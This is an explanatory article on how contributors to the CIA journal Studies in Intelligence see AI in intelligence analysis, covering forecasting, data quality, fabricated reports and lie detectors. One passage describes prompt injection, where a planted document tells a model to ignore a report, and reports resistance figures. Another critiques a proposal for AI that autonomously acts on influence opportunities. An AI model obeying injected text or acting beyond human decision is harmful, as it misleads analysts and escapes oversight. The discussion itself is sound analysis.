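# Artificial Intelligence in Intelligence Analysis: What the CIA's Journal Studies in Intelligence Has Published

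## The journal, its articles on AI, and the standards analysts work to

*Studies in Intelligence* is the professional journal of the US Intelligence Community (IC), the group of government agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), that collect and analyse intelligence. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence runs the journal, which has appeared since 1955, usually four times a year. History and book reviews fill most of a typical issue. Since 2019, the public issues have also carried a debate about how much of an intelligence analyst's work artificial intelligence (AI) can do and how the work changes when AI does it. Most contributors to the debate are serving or former intelligence officers.

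### What the public gets to read

The main readers of CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* are US government officials. According to its front matter, complete issues may stay classified, and outside subscribers receive unclassified extracts as a courtesy. A board of current and former intelligence officers decides what to accept, and its one stated criterion is whether an article contributes to the literature of intelligence. The editors also print a disclaimer that authors speak for themselves and that publication implies no government endorsement of their facts or interpretations. An article by a CIA officer is therefore not CIA policy, and it is a poor guide to what systems the agency runs. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer who wrote for the March 2026 issue, thanks the agency's Prepublication Classification Review Board for reviewing his drafts and warns that he makes few claims about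 current operations.

The public extracts from the December 2015 issue of CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (Vol. 59, No. 4) leave out the issue's first article. Their contents list starts with the next one, which is about automated analysis. In the declassified copy of the issue, censors blanked the first article's entry in the table of contents. The article apparently began on page 1.

Articles can also reach the public years after they were written. Galascione's *An Inevitable Future?* (2023) and Borene's *This Piece Was Written by a Machine* (2023) both date from 2020 but were released publicly in December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. Galascione's first came out internally, and the public version is "slightly updated". The editors reprinted Borene's because large language models (LLMs), the models trained on large amounts of text that underlie chatbots, had since made what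 she anticipated a reality. Both articles are therefore best read as forecasts, and can hardly be faulted for not discussing how ChatGPT behaves. The editor's note does not specify the updates to Galascione's article, however, so any single sentence in it might date from 2023.

### The articles

The public articles on AI and automation from 2015 to June 2026 are these:

- March 2015: Holzer and Moses, in *Autonomous Systems in the Intelligence Community* (2015), consider how autonomous systems could make people better at collecting and interpreting intelligence. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, issued the same paper.
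- December 2015: Yeh, in *The Case for Using Robots in Intelligence Analysis* (2015), makes the case for automated analysis.
- June 2019: Gartin, in *The Future of Analysis* (2019), imagines an analyst at work in 2030. He was then the CIA's deputy associate director for learning and is now the journal's managing editor.
- December 2023: Gleeson, in *Artificial Intelligence for Analysis* (2023), asks what kinds of task suit AI. He is a former director of strategy for analytic systems at the CIA.
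- December 2023: Galascione, a retired CIA officer who spent his career on foreign nuclear weapons development and testing, assumes that machines will replace human analysts and works out the implications.
- December 2023: Borene, a doctoral candidate at King's College London and a former analyst at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the IC, asks how and when machines will enter the work.
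- March 2024: Brown, in *The Incalculable Element* (2024), takes up how swiftly and how thoroughly the IC should adopt generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content on request. He is a futurist at The Aerospace Corporation and a former defence intelligence officer.
- December 2025: two articles in CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* Vol. 69, No. 4 (December 2025). Rachel Grunspan, the retired director of Digital Futures at the CIA, and the CIA strategists Jessica D. Smith and Elizabeth VanderVeen write on spycraft in the AI era. With Andrea Brennan and Daniel Hogan of In-Q-Tel Labs, part of the investment firm that backs technology for the intelligence agencies, they also report on war games in which people and AI play together.
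- March 2026: Mulligan, a researcher at the RAND Corporation who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, argues that AI will make human intelligence (HUMINT), the information that officers obtain from people, more valuable.
- June 2026: Malphurs, in *We Have Been Here Before* (2026), compares today's debate with one from 1960. He belongs to the CIA's Senior Analytic Service.
- June 2026: Debora Pfaff, an associate professor of research at the National Intelligence University, writes in CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* Vol. 70, No. 2 (June 2026) on what she calls the quiet cognitive coup of generative AI.

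The public issues from June 2024 to September 2025 contained no article with AI as its announced subject. The editors devoted September 2024 to intelligence from open sources and published two special issues in December 2024, one of reviews and one on the intelligence reform act of 2004. The next three issues ran pieces on history, counterintelligence and reasoning. The classified issues from those months may well have contained more. But the editors did not label the June 2024 issue as extracts, which suggests that the public version left nothing out that quarter. During these months, developers trained models to reason at length before answering and to carry out tasks as agents. The public series therefore goes from the chatbots of early 2024 to human-AI teams in late 2025, with no article recording the change as it happened.

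### Becker's computer

The journal's interest in the subject is much older than the list. In *The Computer*, a winter 1960 article that the CIA kept confidential until 1995, Becker went through the intelligence process to find where electronic data processing might help. The first problem he raised, which proved lasting, was that computers could do nothing with reports on paper. Retyping them all in Washington was too big a job, so he wanted typewriters in the field that would punch a coded tape while the officer typed.

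Once reports came in that form, a machine could sort them. The National Security Agency was already experimenting with analyst "profiles", lists of chosen words and phrases that a computer compared with incoming text, flagging matches for the analyst. The appeal is clear, since about 1,500 documents a day were coming into the central library. Other programs wrote crude abstracts. They counted the words in an article, ignored the common ones, and printed the four or five sentences that scored highest on the rest. Becker was less enthusiastic about machine translation than the newspapers were. He wrote that it could produce intelligible text in bulk, but that smooth prose might be many years off, and he doubted that the quality would be good enough for intelligence work. Smooth machine translation did take more than half a century to arrive.

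Becker gave as much thought to the organisation as to the machines. He wrote that a coordinated changeover would take five to seven years and might cost tens of millions of dollars, and that agencies would have to retrain their existing staff because there were no experienced people to hire. To reassure officers who feared that the machine would take over, he cited the experience of businesses, where computers had so far neither reduced staff nor replaced individuals. That evidence was thin, because it covered only a few years of early adoption.

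His best-known warning is that the machine "does not 'think'". His reason was that a computer of 1960 ran through operations that a programmer had set out step by step, after trying to foresee every eventuality. He blamed the impression that computers think partly on the vocabulary of operators, who said that a computer "analyzes" and even "evaluates".

In the 1962 article *Some Far-Out Thoughts on Computers*, Clotworthy wondered whether coffee crops, bullfight attendance and refrigerator sales might help predict the next president of Guatemala. By 1964, according to Mulligan, the CIA was worried about Soviet work on AI, including a system that learned from examples to judge the severity of burns. Brown recounts that in the following decades, intelligence agencies used machine learning mainly on data from technical collection, for instance to find irregularities in overhead imagery. People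 still did most of the work on written reports, the material analysts spend most of their day on.

### How a language model produces text

LLMs changed that, and they do not work like the programs Becker described. Nobody writes out the steps. Developers take an enormous body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights, billions of them, so that the tokens that really came next would have been more probable. In later rounds of training, people or other programs score whole answers and the algorithm shifts the weights towards the kind that score well. When a user then makes a request, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The probability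 of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each w is a token and the bar means "given". Gleeson has a good example of what this can do with a loose instruction. Asked for a French poem about frogs wearing hats, ChatGPT produces a passable one, because it can infer the unstated rules of the task.

The same procedure can produce a hallucination, a fluent statement of something false or invented. A model generates likely text, and when a fact appears rarely or never in its training data, a false sentence may be as likely as the true one. A model asked for the title of a report that does not exist may easily produce a plausible one. Scoring can make hallucination more common if a lucky guess earns credit and "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers have cut the error rate by letting models search documents and by training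 them to decline to answer, but a model can still misstate a document it has just retrieved. Intelligence work makes the problem harder because secret reporting should not be in the training data. A model has to retrieve that reporting from the analyst's files when asked a question, or answer without it.

### What an all-source analyst does

An all-source analyst assesses foreign questions using every kind of reporting available, secret and public. Gartin, who had run the staff of the President's Daily Brief and the CIA's school for analysts, summarized the job as "read stuff, write stuff". He calls the step between reading and writing sense-making, in which the analyst fits a new development into a framework they already have and uses it to anticipate what comes next.

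An analyst asked whether a state is about to resume nuclear testing may have satellite pictures of digging at an old site, an intercepted conversation, an agent's second-hand report and a speech in the local press. The analyst weighs each piece of evidence, considering, for example, whether the agent was in a position to know and whether the digging could be for a mine or for show. The analyst then looks for what is missing, asks collectors to go after it, reaches a judgement, drafts it and takes it through editorial review. If another agency reads the evidence differently, the analyst should tell the reader. The product may be a short item on this week's events or a long estimate of the next five years. *Back to the Future*, an article on the CIA's website, sorts the work into four types: foundational (the basic facts), current, estimative and warning.

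The framework is the weak point. In 1962 Sherman Kent, the founding figure of American intelligence analysis, oversaw an estimate that the Soviet Union would not place strategic weapons in Cuba, when it was already doing so. Kent later maintained that no estimating process could predict when an enemy was about to make a dramatically wrong decision. Gartin does not accept this as a general excuse, because similar failures recurred in every later decade. He concludes that it is not enough to have very smart and very similar people read a lot of reports.

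### Intelligence Community Directive 203

The IC formally responded to such failures with a set of rules. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, replaced a 2007 version and applies to every analytic product of every IC agency. Its five standards require analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, and based on all available sources, and to follow nine rules of analytic tradecraft, the methods analysts use to weigh evidence and state conclusions.

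Sourcing comes first among the nine. A product should identify the sources, data and methods behind its judgements and describe their quality, including a source's access, motives and possible bias, and the chance of deliberate deception. The next rule concerns uncertainty, and here the directive is unusually exact. An analyst who states a likelihood must take the words from one of two scales:

| First scale | Second scale | Probability |
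|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts' confidence in a judgment depends on how good the evidence and logic are, not on how likely the event is. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In the testing example, the analyst could write that a test is very likely, then say in a new sentence that confidence is low because the judgment relies on one agent.

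Analysts must also distinguish reported information from their own assumptions, and explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong. They must assess plausible alternative hypotheses and name indicators that would make one of them more likely. The remaining rules require relevance to the reader, clear argument, an explanation of any change from earlier judgements, accuracy, and useful graphics. Under the directive's accuracy rule, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to avoid being wrong.

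The objectivity standard requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning, and to use techniques that expose bias. In practice this often means structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures such as listing competing hypotheses and testing each against the evidence. Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin, in *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence* (2022), surveyed 108 professionals and found strong endorsement of every part of the directive. This endorsement does not prove that the rules improve judgement, and Gartin sees merit in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's argument that structured techniques do not necessarily give better results.

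ODNI has amended the directive twice since 2015, both times on administrative matters. One amendment deals with the ombuds who hears analysts' complaints about bias and politicisation. It is dated 21 January 2022, which must be an error because it cites a memorandum from August of that year. The other, which is undated, requires agency heads to train their analysts in the standards every year. The directive, including both amendments, does not mention AI. Its sourcing rule probably applies to AI anyway, because it covers "methodologies" as well as sources. On that reading, an analyst who bases a judgement on a model's summary of a thousand cables must tell the reader how far the summary can be trusted.

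## Which parts of an analyst's job machines could take over

Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's meetings or watch its missile sites, so they delegate the watching and interpreting to an intelligence service. Martin (a pen name) defines intelligence as this delegation in *AI and Expertise*, a September 2026 article in the journal. The other contributors accept that analysts can in turn delegate some of the work to machines, but they disagree about how much. Their proposals range from summarizing incoming reports to doing the whole job.

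### Updates and summaries

Borene would give machines the smallest share of the job. By Brown's account of her argument, generative programs could take on routine updates and summaries of fragmentary reporting, with people checking the results. This work takes up much of an analyst's time, so handing it over could still change the job a good deal. The time saved depends on how long the checking takes. Analysts can check a sentence in a summary against the report it came from, but to find out what the summary omitted, they have to read all the reports.

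Brown calls himself a sceptic but accepts most of this. In 2018 he wrote in War on the Rocks that within a few years AI would probably replace the analysts who mainly edit spreadsheets and write situation reports. In 2024 he also expected software to draft emails and travel reports, pick out targets in overhead imagery, and become far better than today's best specialists at working out where a photograph was taken.

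### Gartin's analyst in 2030

Gartin expects human analysts to remain, but in far smaller numbers. AI would sift data, spot discontinuities and synthesise results, while analysts would supply theory and structure. His example is an analyst who covers an invented country, Farlandia. Six months ago she judged that the prime minister's coalition might break up and that a recession could bring on elections. Her digital assistant now shows her that output has fallen for a third quarter, that the prime minister's husband has moved $137 million abroad and is preparing to flee, and that negative comments on social media are up 27 percent. It also warns her that a report she relied on heavily came from a source who invents information.

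That warning is perhaps the best argument in the example for using a machine. Finding every past judgement that rests on a discredited report is clerical work that requires no opinion about Farlandia, and a computer can do it for every paper an agency has ever issued.

The assistant's numbers need more care. A prediction market, in which traders bet on events and the price serves as a probability, puts the chance that the prime minister will dissolve parliament by the end of 2030 at 63 percent, up from 44 percent a week earlier. On the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, the event has gone from "unlikely" to "likely". A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

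B = (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if she dissolves parliament | Score if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (last week) | 0.3136 | 0.1936 |
| 63% (this week) | 0.1369 | 0.3969 |
| 50% (for comparison) | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Raising the forecast from 44 to 63 percent improves the score by 0.1767 if she dissolves parliament and worsens it by 0.2033 if she does not. The change therefore improves the expected score only if the true probability is above 53.5 percent, the midpoint of the two forecasts. Nobody can observe that probability or determine it from a single outcome, so forecasters average their scores over many questions.

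The assistant also offers a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. It is 67 percent, "slightly above the prediction market". But the base rate is for no-confidence votes, and the market is on whether parliament will be dissolved. A government can survive a no-confidence vote, and in many countries a prime minister can dissolve parliament without one. An analyst in a hurry could easily think the two figures confirm each other because they are close, but they do not.

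Her own accuracy rating has dropped three points to 47 percent, which the assistant describes as slightly worse than a coin flip, and she cannot receive a performance bonus. The coin comparison works only for yes-or-no questions, where guessing is right half the time on average. If the question is whether the coalition will survive, collapse or re-form with new partners, a random guess is right a third of the time, so 47 percent is better than chance. Even on yes-or-no questions, the number of forecasts matters. Fourteen right out of 30 is 47 percent, and random guessing would score that low or lower about 43 percent of the time. A simple percentage also gives the same credit to a correct call made at 55 percent confidence as to one made at 95 percent, while the Brier score gives more credit to the second. An analyst could also raise her rating and regain her bonus by choosing easier questions.

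Gartin admits that the scene may be a little disturbing. Most of his five recommendations would bring it closer all the same:

- Treat data-driven analysis as mainstream analysis, so that every analyst can use data science even if few are data scientists.
- Make sure that structured analytic techniques deliver improvements that can be measured.
- Shorten the feedback loop, so that results reach analysts sooner.
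- Measure and reward accuracy at the lowest possible level of the organisation, while allowing that an analyst is sometimes wrong for the right reasons.
- Hire and keep agile people, and go on training them throughout their careers.

Very little of this requires AI. Bobby W., then a serving CIA analyst, made a similar case six months later in *The Limits of Prediction* (2019). He wrote that agencies promote people for mastering accepted analytic practice rather than for being right, and he wanted accuracy and calibration to count towards training and promotion.

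### Replacing the intelligence cycle

For more than 80 years, intelligence agencies have organised their work as a cycle of collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) proposes replacing this cycle with a network of teams in which people and AI systems share tasks and carry out all four activities at once.

The foundation phase is close to what Borene had in mind. AI automates repetitive tasks and processes large datasets, while officers supervise that work and verify the output instead of doing it themselves. In the collaboration phase, AI works as a partner to officers and draws on many kinds of source, while officers guide the hypotheses and plan for scenarios. The systems would also "synthesize new data to fill gaps". This could mean combining newly arrived reports, which is ordinary analysis, or generating data where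 none exists, which would conflict with the directive's rule that analysts must distinguish reported information from assumption.

The last phase, strategic architecting, goes beyond analysis. AI monitors world events and "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities to influence adversarial behavior", while human-AI teams devise influence operations together. People remain responsible for oversight, ethics and the final decision, but this is hard to reconcile with the AI's role, since a system that exploits an opportunity autonomously has already made a decision. The teams could also act within their mission without referring decisions to their superiors.

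Grunspan and colleagues say that all this depends on substantial advances in AI, and they call for research to begin. Their article sets out a general direction, without dates for the phases or an estimate of cost. Only the foundation phase resembles anything the agency has publicly said it is building in the near term.

In *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, Russo (2026) objects to this direction, citing Directive 203's standard of political independence, which bars analysts from shaping their work for advocacy. He welcomes AI that strengthens sourcing, clarifies uncertainty or tests assumptions, but he worries about mission creep, in which AI becomes the reason for turning intelligence into a means of intervention.

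The original article comes closest to answering Russo when it has people guide the AI and make sure that its strategies are ethical and serve national security. That addresses control, but Russo's concern is independence. The CIA has long done both analysis and covert operations, but it keeps them in separate directorates. In the proposed teams, the people and systems that design an intervention would also assess its results and adapt it. An analyst who helped plan an influence campaign would find it hard to report that it had failed. Russo's objection stands unless someone outside the team assesses the results.

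### Analysis without analysts

Galascione goes furthest, by assuming that human analysis will end. He found the future Gartin described familiar, "the same basic job" with better and more reliable tools, and saw it as a step towards something very different. He declines to argue about when human analysis will end, and works backwards from that end to what agencies should do now. This is the premise of a thought experiment, so support for it has to come from elsewhere. Brown cites him as an example of the almost evangelical advocates of generative AI, which seems a little unfair, since he was posing a thought experiment and wrote before ChatGPT existed.

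In *Software-Defined Intelligence* (2026), Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the IC itself could become obsolete "before it knows it" unless it radically changes how it works.

### Brown's case for the human analyst

Brown's argument against replacement starts from the kind of question that analysts face. Whether a missile is at a given site is a factual question that a better sensor may answer, but a leader may not yet have decided whether to go to war. Gregory Treverton, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, calls questions like the second one mysteries, and Brown holds that the more important intelligence questions are mostly mysteries. They depend on will, intent and complex systems that interact unpredictably.

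Generative models, he continues, are good at arranging regularities, whereas irregularities cause intelligence failures. No amount of data will make it possible to forecast a truly novel event. Experts make up for what is missing with tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that they use but may be unable to state. They also need empathy. Intelligence is mostly about a small number of leaders, and individuals are much harder to predict than crowds, so analysts steep themselves in a country's language and history until they can see a problem as its leaders do. (Brown adds that adversaries lie, which bears more on the data than on who should do the job.)

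Brown's argument is weakest on novel events. If no amount of data can make them predictable, people can't predict them either, yet his argument requires people to do better than machines. Research on human forecasting gives him little support. For *Expert Political Judgment*, the 2005 book that Gartin cites, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that simple rules, such as projecting the recent trend, did at least as well as the experts. Bobby W. draws a similar conclusion from later research. Analysts do well when they extend the present a short way into the future, but even a seasoned analyst is "throwing darts" when forecasting a break with the past or looking several years ahead.

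He gives two examples that bear on intent. In 1983 a panel of senior reviewers studied the judgements that had preceded large historical surprises and traced the worst errors to forecasts of a single outcome that rested on the prevailing wisdom and favoured continuity. A seat in a foreign country's cabinet meeting is about as much access to intent as a spy could hope for, but a senior analyst once told him that even this would not be enough to predict what that country would do.

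Bobby W. applies the same limit to machines. Replying in part to Gartin, he expects AI to process more of the raw information and to improve short-range forecasts and scenarios, but not to free analysts from what he calls "prediction purgatory". He cites a 2017 article in *Science* by Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann, who found that data-driven methods could detect rising tension but could not by themselves predict political violence. If he is right, the regular, short-range forecasts that analysts make best are also the easiest to automate.

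Tests of AI forecasting support the same conclusion. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with the public and with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The models had already overtaken the median member of the public. At their rate of improvement, they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, and developers have since released much stronger models. The questions come from prediction markets and from public data series such as share prices and counts of violent incidents. Good scores are therefore strong evidence of skill at short-range forecasting from open information, but much weaker evidence that a model could predict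 what a leader will do when the decision surprises everybody.

Brown's point about tacit knowledge needs adjusting too. Expertise that nobody can put into words was an obstacle for the programs of Becker's day, but language models can pick up unstated rules from examples. They cannot learn from experience that nobody recorded, such as a desk officer's sense years ago that an ambassador was bluffing. So the human advantage probably lies more in unrecorded experience than in intuition, and it shrinks as agencies record more.

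### Whether models only mimic

Some contributors think the limit lies in what a language model is. Gleeson wrote of chatbots in 2023 that "mimic is the key word here," arguing that they do not understand the data they process. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, states that AI cannot think. In support, she notes that a language model asked whether it can reason will answer that it generates patterns and cannot generate new knowledge. This is weak evidence, because a model's description of itself reflects its training, and someone who believes that models cannot think has little reason to rely on a model's answer to that question.

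By the time Pfaff wrote, language models had already helped to produce new knowledge that is hard to dispute. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs, a second program scores their output, and the best ones go back to the model to improve on. FunSearch found a cap set (a collection of grid points with no three in a line) of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest known before had 496. A computer can check such a set point by point. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov and colleagues, presents a later system from the same company that found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. Both results were new, so the models could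 not have copied them. Gleeson could still say that the models do not understand what they found. But even if a model only mimics, an agency cannot conclude that it will never find something its analysts have missed.

Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because all the premises are available and a program can verify every step. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both relied on automatic checks to discard the models' many bad attempts, but no program can verify an agency's assessment of what Farlandia's prime minister intends. A model might reuse an existing idea, settle for its first attempt, miss the key finding or rate its own draft above a better human one, and no automatic check would catch the mistake. Such work would fall short of Directive 203, which asks for alternative hypotheses and clear main judgements, so a person would still have to check that the machine had provided both.

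### What the CIA says it is doing

The CIA's stated near-term plans fall somewhere between Borene's and Gartin's views. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms will help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) gives a two-year timetable for this. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents and treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", which is much closer to the later phases that Grunspan and colleagues describe.

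News outlets described the AI-generated report differently. Defense One reported only that the agency used AI to generate it. Semafor reported that no humans were involved, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it fully autonomous. A person who chose the topic, selected the sources or approved the text would have done a good part of the work. The type of document is also unclear. At the CIA, an "intelligence report" can be an assessment or a write-up of what one source said, and a write-up is far easier to automate.

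It was not the first machine-written report in the IC, either. Years earlier, ODNI had held a contest, the Xpress Challenge, in which a program produced a 526-word paper on military AI within seconds. InsideHook's *This Intelligence Report Was Written by an Algorithm* describes the paper as a jumble of oddly arranged facts and abandoned subjects that still delighted officials. Current models write far better, so fluent prose is no longer much evidence of sound analysis.

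*CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes Director John Ratcliffe as saying that the CIA cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. Ellis promised that the new tools "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but he also said that they would help to draft key judgements, which are the main conclusions of an assessment and often the only part that a busy reader takes in. An analyst who begins with a machine's draft of those conclusions may well correct it, but she is then working from the draft as well as the evidence.

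## Whether analysts can rely on the data and the answers

Gleeson expects analysts to decide quickly whether to believe a model's answers. From his experience with an earlier generation of commercial AI, he predicts that they will start with questions they can already answer and dismiss the model if its answers differ from theirs. His own simple test is similar. The user asks about a familiar issue and checks whether the answer fits their understanding and is at least as detailed as the Wikipedia page.

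Gleeson is probably right about how analysts will judge a model, but their test is a poor one because it rewards agreement with the expert. A model that reported Soviet missiles in Cuba in September 1962 would have failed it, although it was correct. Gleeson allows for such mistakes when he says that analysts will judge the model "rightfully or wrongfully".

Experts also want to see the sources and the reasoning, as they would from a colleague. Gleeson writes that an unexplained assertion might as well have come from a fortune cookie. The chatbots of 2023 did not show users what information an answer was based on or how the model had weighed it.

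### The agency's own records

Gleeson would have agencies work on their records before turning to the model, because the best model may look "embarrassingly unsophisticated" a year after an agency buys it, while the agency keeps its files. His forecast has held up well. He took some definitions from Google's Bard, a name Google dropped two months after his article came out.

Cleaning and tagging those files is nobody's main job. Software engineers prefer to build things that users will see, and agencies do not assess analysts on this work. A data engineer who doesn't know the subject cannot tell which details matter, because much of that knowledge is tacit.

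Gleeson thinks an agency could recover some of this knowledge from logs of how analysts use its computer systems. Analysts open, tag, file and cite only the documents they think important, so the logs record judgements that nobody wrote down. A search system could use the logs to weight documents, ranking a cable that six specialists filed and two cited above one that everybody closed after ten seconds. He would also train models on analysts' papers and talks to show how expert thinking on an issue had changed.

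The weights would also preserve old mistakes. Before the 2003 Iraq war, American analysts relied heavily on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. A system that ranked documents by use would have moved his reports towards the top and unopened reports towards the bottom, including any with warnings that analysts had missed. The agency would at least have to lower the weight of a source's reports once it had discredited the source.

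Gleeson suggests reconsidering the idea of a chief knowledge officer, because information technologists seldom know the analysts' subjects or tradecraft. The officer would represent analysts and their readers, and would work with the chief data and technology officers to make the agency's holdings, from raw reports to finished papers, usable by AI. Appointing an officer would not in itself clean the records, though. Data scientists are often said to spend 60 percent of their time cleaning data. Gleeson asks whether agencies spend the same share of their AI money on it, and thinks they probably don't.

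### An A/B test with invented numbers

Gleeson proposes an A/B test to find out how much clean data helps. The same model answers the same questions twice, first from the records as they stand and then from a cleaned and enriched version. He hopes the test will also show how AI tools compare, but the agency would have to repeat it with every model under consideration.

Suppose an agency writes 200 questions about Farlandia, Gartin's imaginary country, and has established the answers independently. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses two points. All the figures here are invented:

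| Model and data | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, raw | 120 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Model X, cleaned | 150 | 30 | 20 | 110 |
| Model Y, raw | 130 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Model Y, cleaned | 148 | 12 | 40 | 68 |

Cleaning the data adds 90 points to X and 58 to Y. The gap between the two models is smaller, at 10 points on raw data and 42 on cleaned data. A real result like this would support Gleeson's view that the data matter more than the brand.

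The scoring rule matters as well. An agency that counted only right answers would prefer Y on raw data, because Y guesses more. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of work by OpenAI, sets out the company's proposal for scoring that deters confident errors. If a wrong answer costs c points, a model whose chance of being right is p gains by answering only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

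With c = 2, the model should answer only when its confidence is above two-thirds. An agency that fears false answers more could set c at 9, which would raise the threshold to 90 percent.

Writing the questions is harder than scoring the answers. The people who clean the records should not see the questions, or they may tag exactly the documents the test needs. Because every question must have a known answer, the test mostly measures whether a model can find facts in the files. It leaves out most of the questions about intent that Brown considers more important.

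### False reports in clean files

Data cleaning can fix a misspelled name but not a well-formatted report that is untrue. Brown objects that foreign services deliberately feed agencies false information through recruited agents and even through satellite data. He compares analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone keeps stealing pieces and adding others from a different puzzle. He expects AI-generated content to make this problem worse.

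In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) warns that an agency's own agents may use language models to fabricate reports. An agent who has lost his access, or wants more money, could give a model the names of his colleagues, the structure of his ministry and his past reports, and ask it for plausible new reports. He could run the model on his own computer, where the local security service is less likely to notice. Including notes on what his case officer (the CIA officer who handles him) usually asks would make the fabrications more persuasive.

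People with no secrets to sell could do the same. A programme manager in a foreign ministry, for example, has a suitable job title, and a model can supply the backstory and any number of reports. Making convincing fake photographs and documents used to require an intelligence service's help, but any fabricator can now generate them.

Mulligan writes that agents "may already" be doing this. He cites no case, but the danger is plausible. A model has no access to the ministry's secrets either, so its inventions should eventually conflict with true reporting from other sources, if the agency has any. The risk is greatest when the agent is the only source, which is also when his reports are most valuable.

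An adversary can also attack the model that reads the files. In a prompt injection, a document contains text that the model treats as an instruction, for example to ignore a certain report. Developers have made progress in preventing this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports resistance of 99.79 percent in automated tests, compared with 96.23 percent for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In harder tests by the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent, down from 27.0 percent. A foreign intelligence service could make many more than 15 attempts. Even a model that ignores every hidden instruction may still repeat false information when it summarizes a forged cable.

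### Machines that detect lies

AI might also help to catch fabricators. Brown expects it to spot micro-expressions, brief involuntary movements of the face, when officers interview sources. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, though he says it would perform less well in the field. He suggests that an AI officer could make first contact with walk-ins, the people who turn up uninvited to offer secrets.

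Deception detection would probably be far less accurate in practice than in published tests. *Deception detection based on micro-expression and feature selection methods* (Yuan, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported 98.07 percent accuracy on a public set of "real-life" videos and 98.23 percent on another set, MU3D. The "real-life" set is almost certainly the Real-life Trial collection of courtroom clips, which *Can lies be faked?* (2022) identifies as the only public video set of high-stakes lies. Its small size, only 121 videos, is therefore a bigger weakness than any reliance on laboratory footage.

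Mambreyan and Punskaya, in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, showed that a program can score well on those clips without detecting lies. They trained a program to recognise the speaker's sex, then labelled every woman a liar and every man truthful. According to *Can lies be faked?*, this method scored 64.6 percent, while people detect lies about 54 percent of the time.

Detectors also do badly on unfamiliar material. The system in *DecepGPT* (2026) reached 87.8 percent on the courtroom clips but averaged only 60.1 percent on data sets it had not been trained on. *LegalEye*, another courtroom system, leaves out micro-expressions because earlier studies had found them rare and, on their own, not much better than chance.

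Suppose 50 of an agency's 1,000 sources are fabricators, and the detector is equally accurate on liars and honest people. At 98 percent accuracy, it would correctly flag 49 fabricators and wrongly flag 19 honest sources. At 60 percent, it would correctly flag 30 fabricators and wrongly flag 380 honest sources.

### Why tested human sources might gain value

Mulligan argues that disinformation will nevertheless make human sources more valuable. He imagines an adversary that generates ten fake phone calls for every real one worth intercepting. If there are 20 real calls a day, eavesdroppers collect 220 and cannot tell which 20 to believe. A human agent may know that a call took place but not what the callers said, so the two kinds of collection are useful together. Human reporting also comes in amounts officers can manage.

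This argument holds only if the agency has good reason to trust the agent. Agencies test agents partly by comparing their reports with intercepts and photographs, so an adversary who fills those channels with fakes also weakens the check on agents. The argument is therefore stronger for agents who proved reliable before the fakes appeared than for new recruits, who could use a language model to fabricate reports.

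### Training data in English

Brown objects that training data covers a narrow part of the online world that is predominantly white, male and English-speaking. He jokes that such data might suit foreign intelligence services better than American ones.

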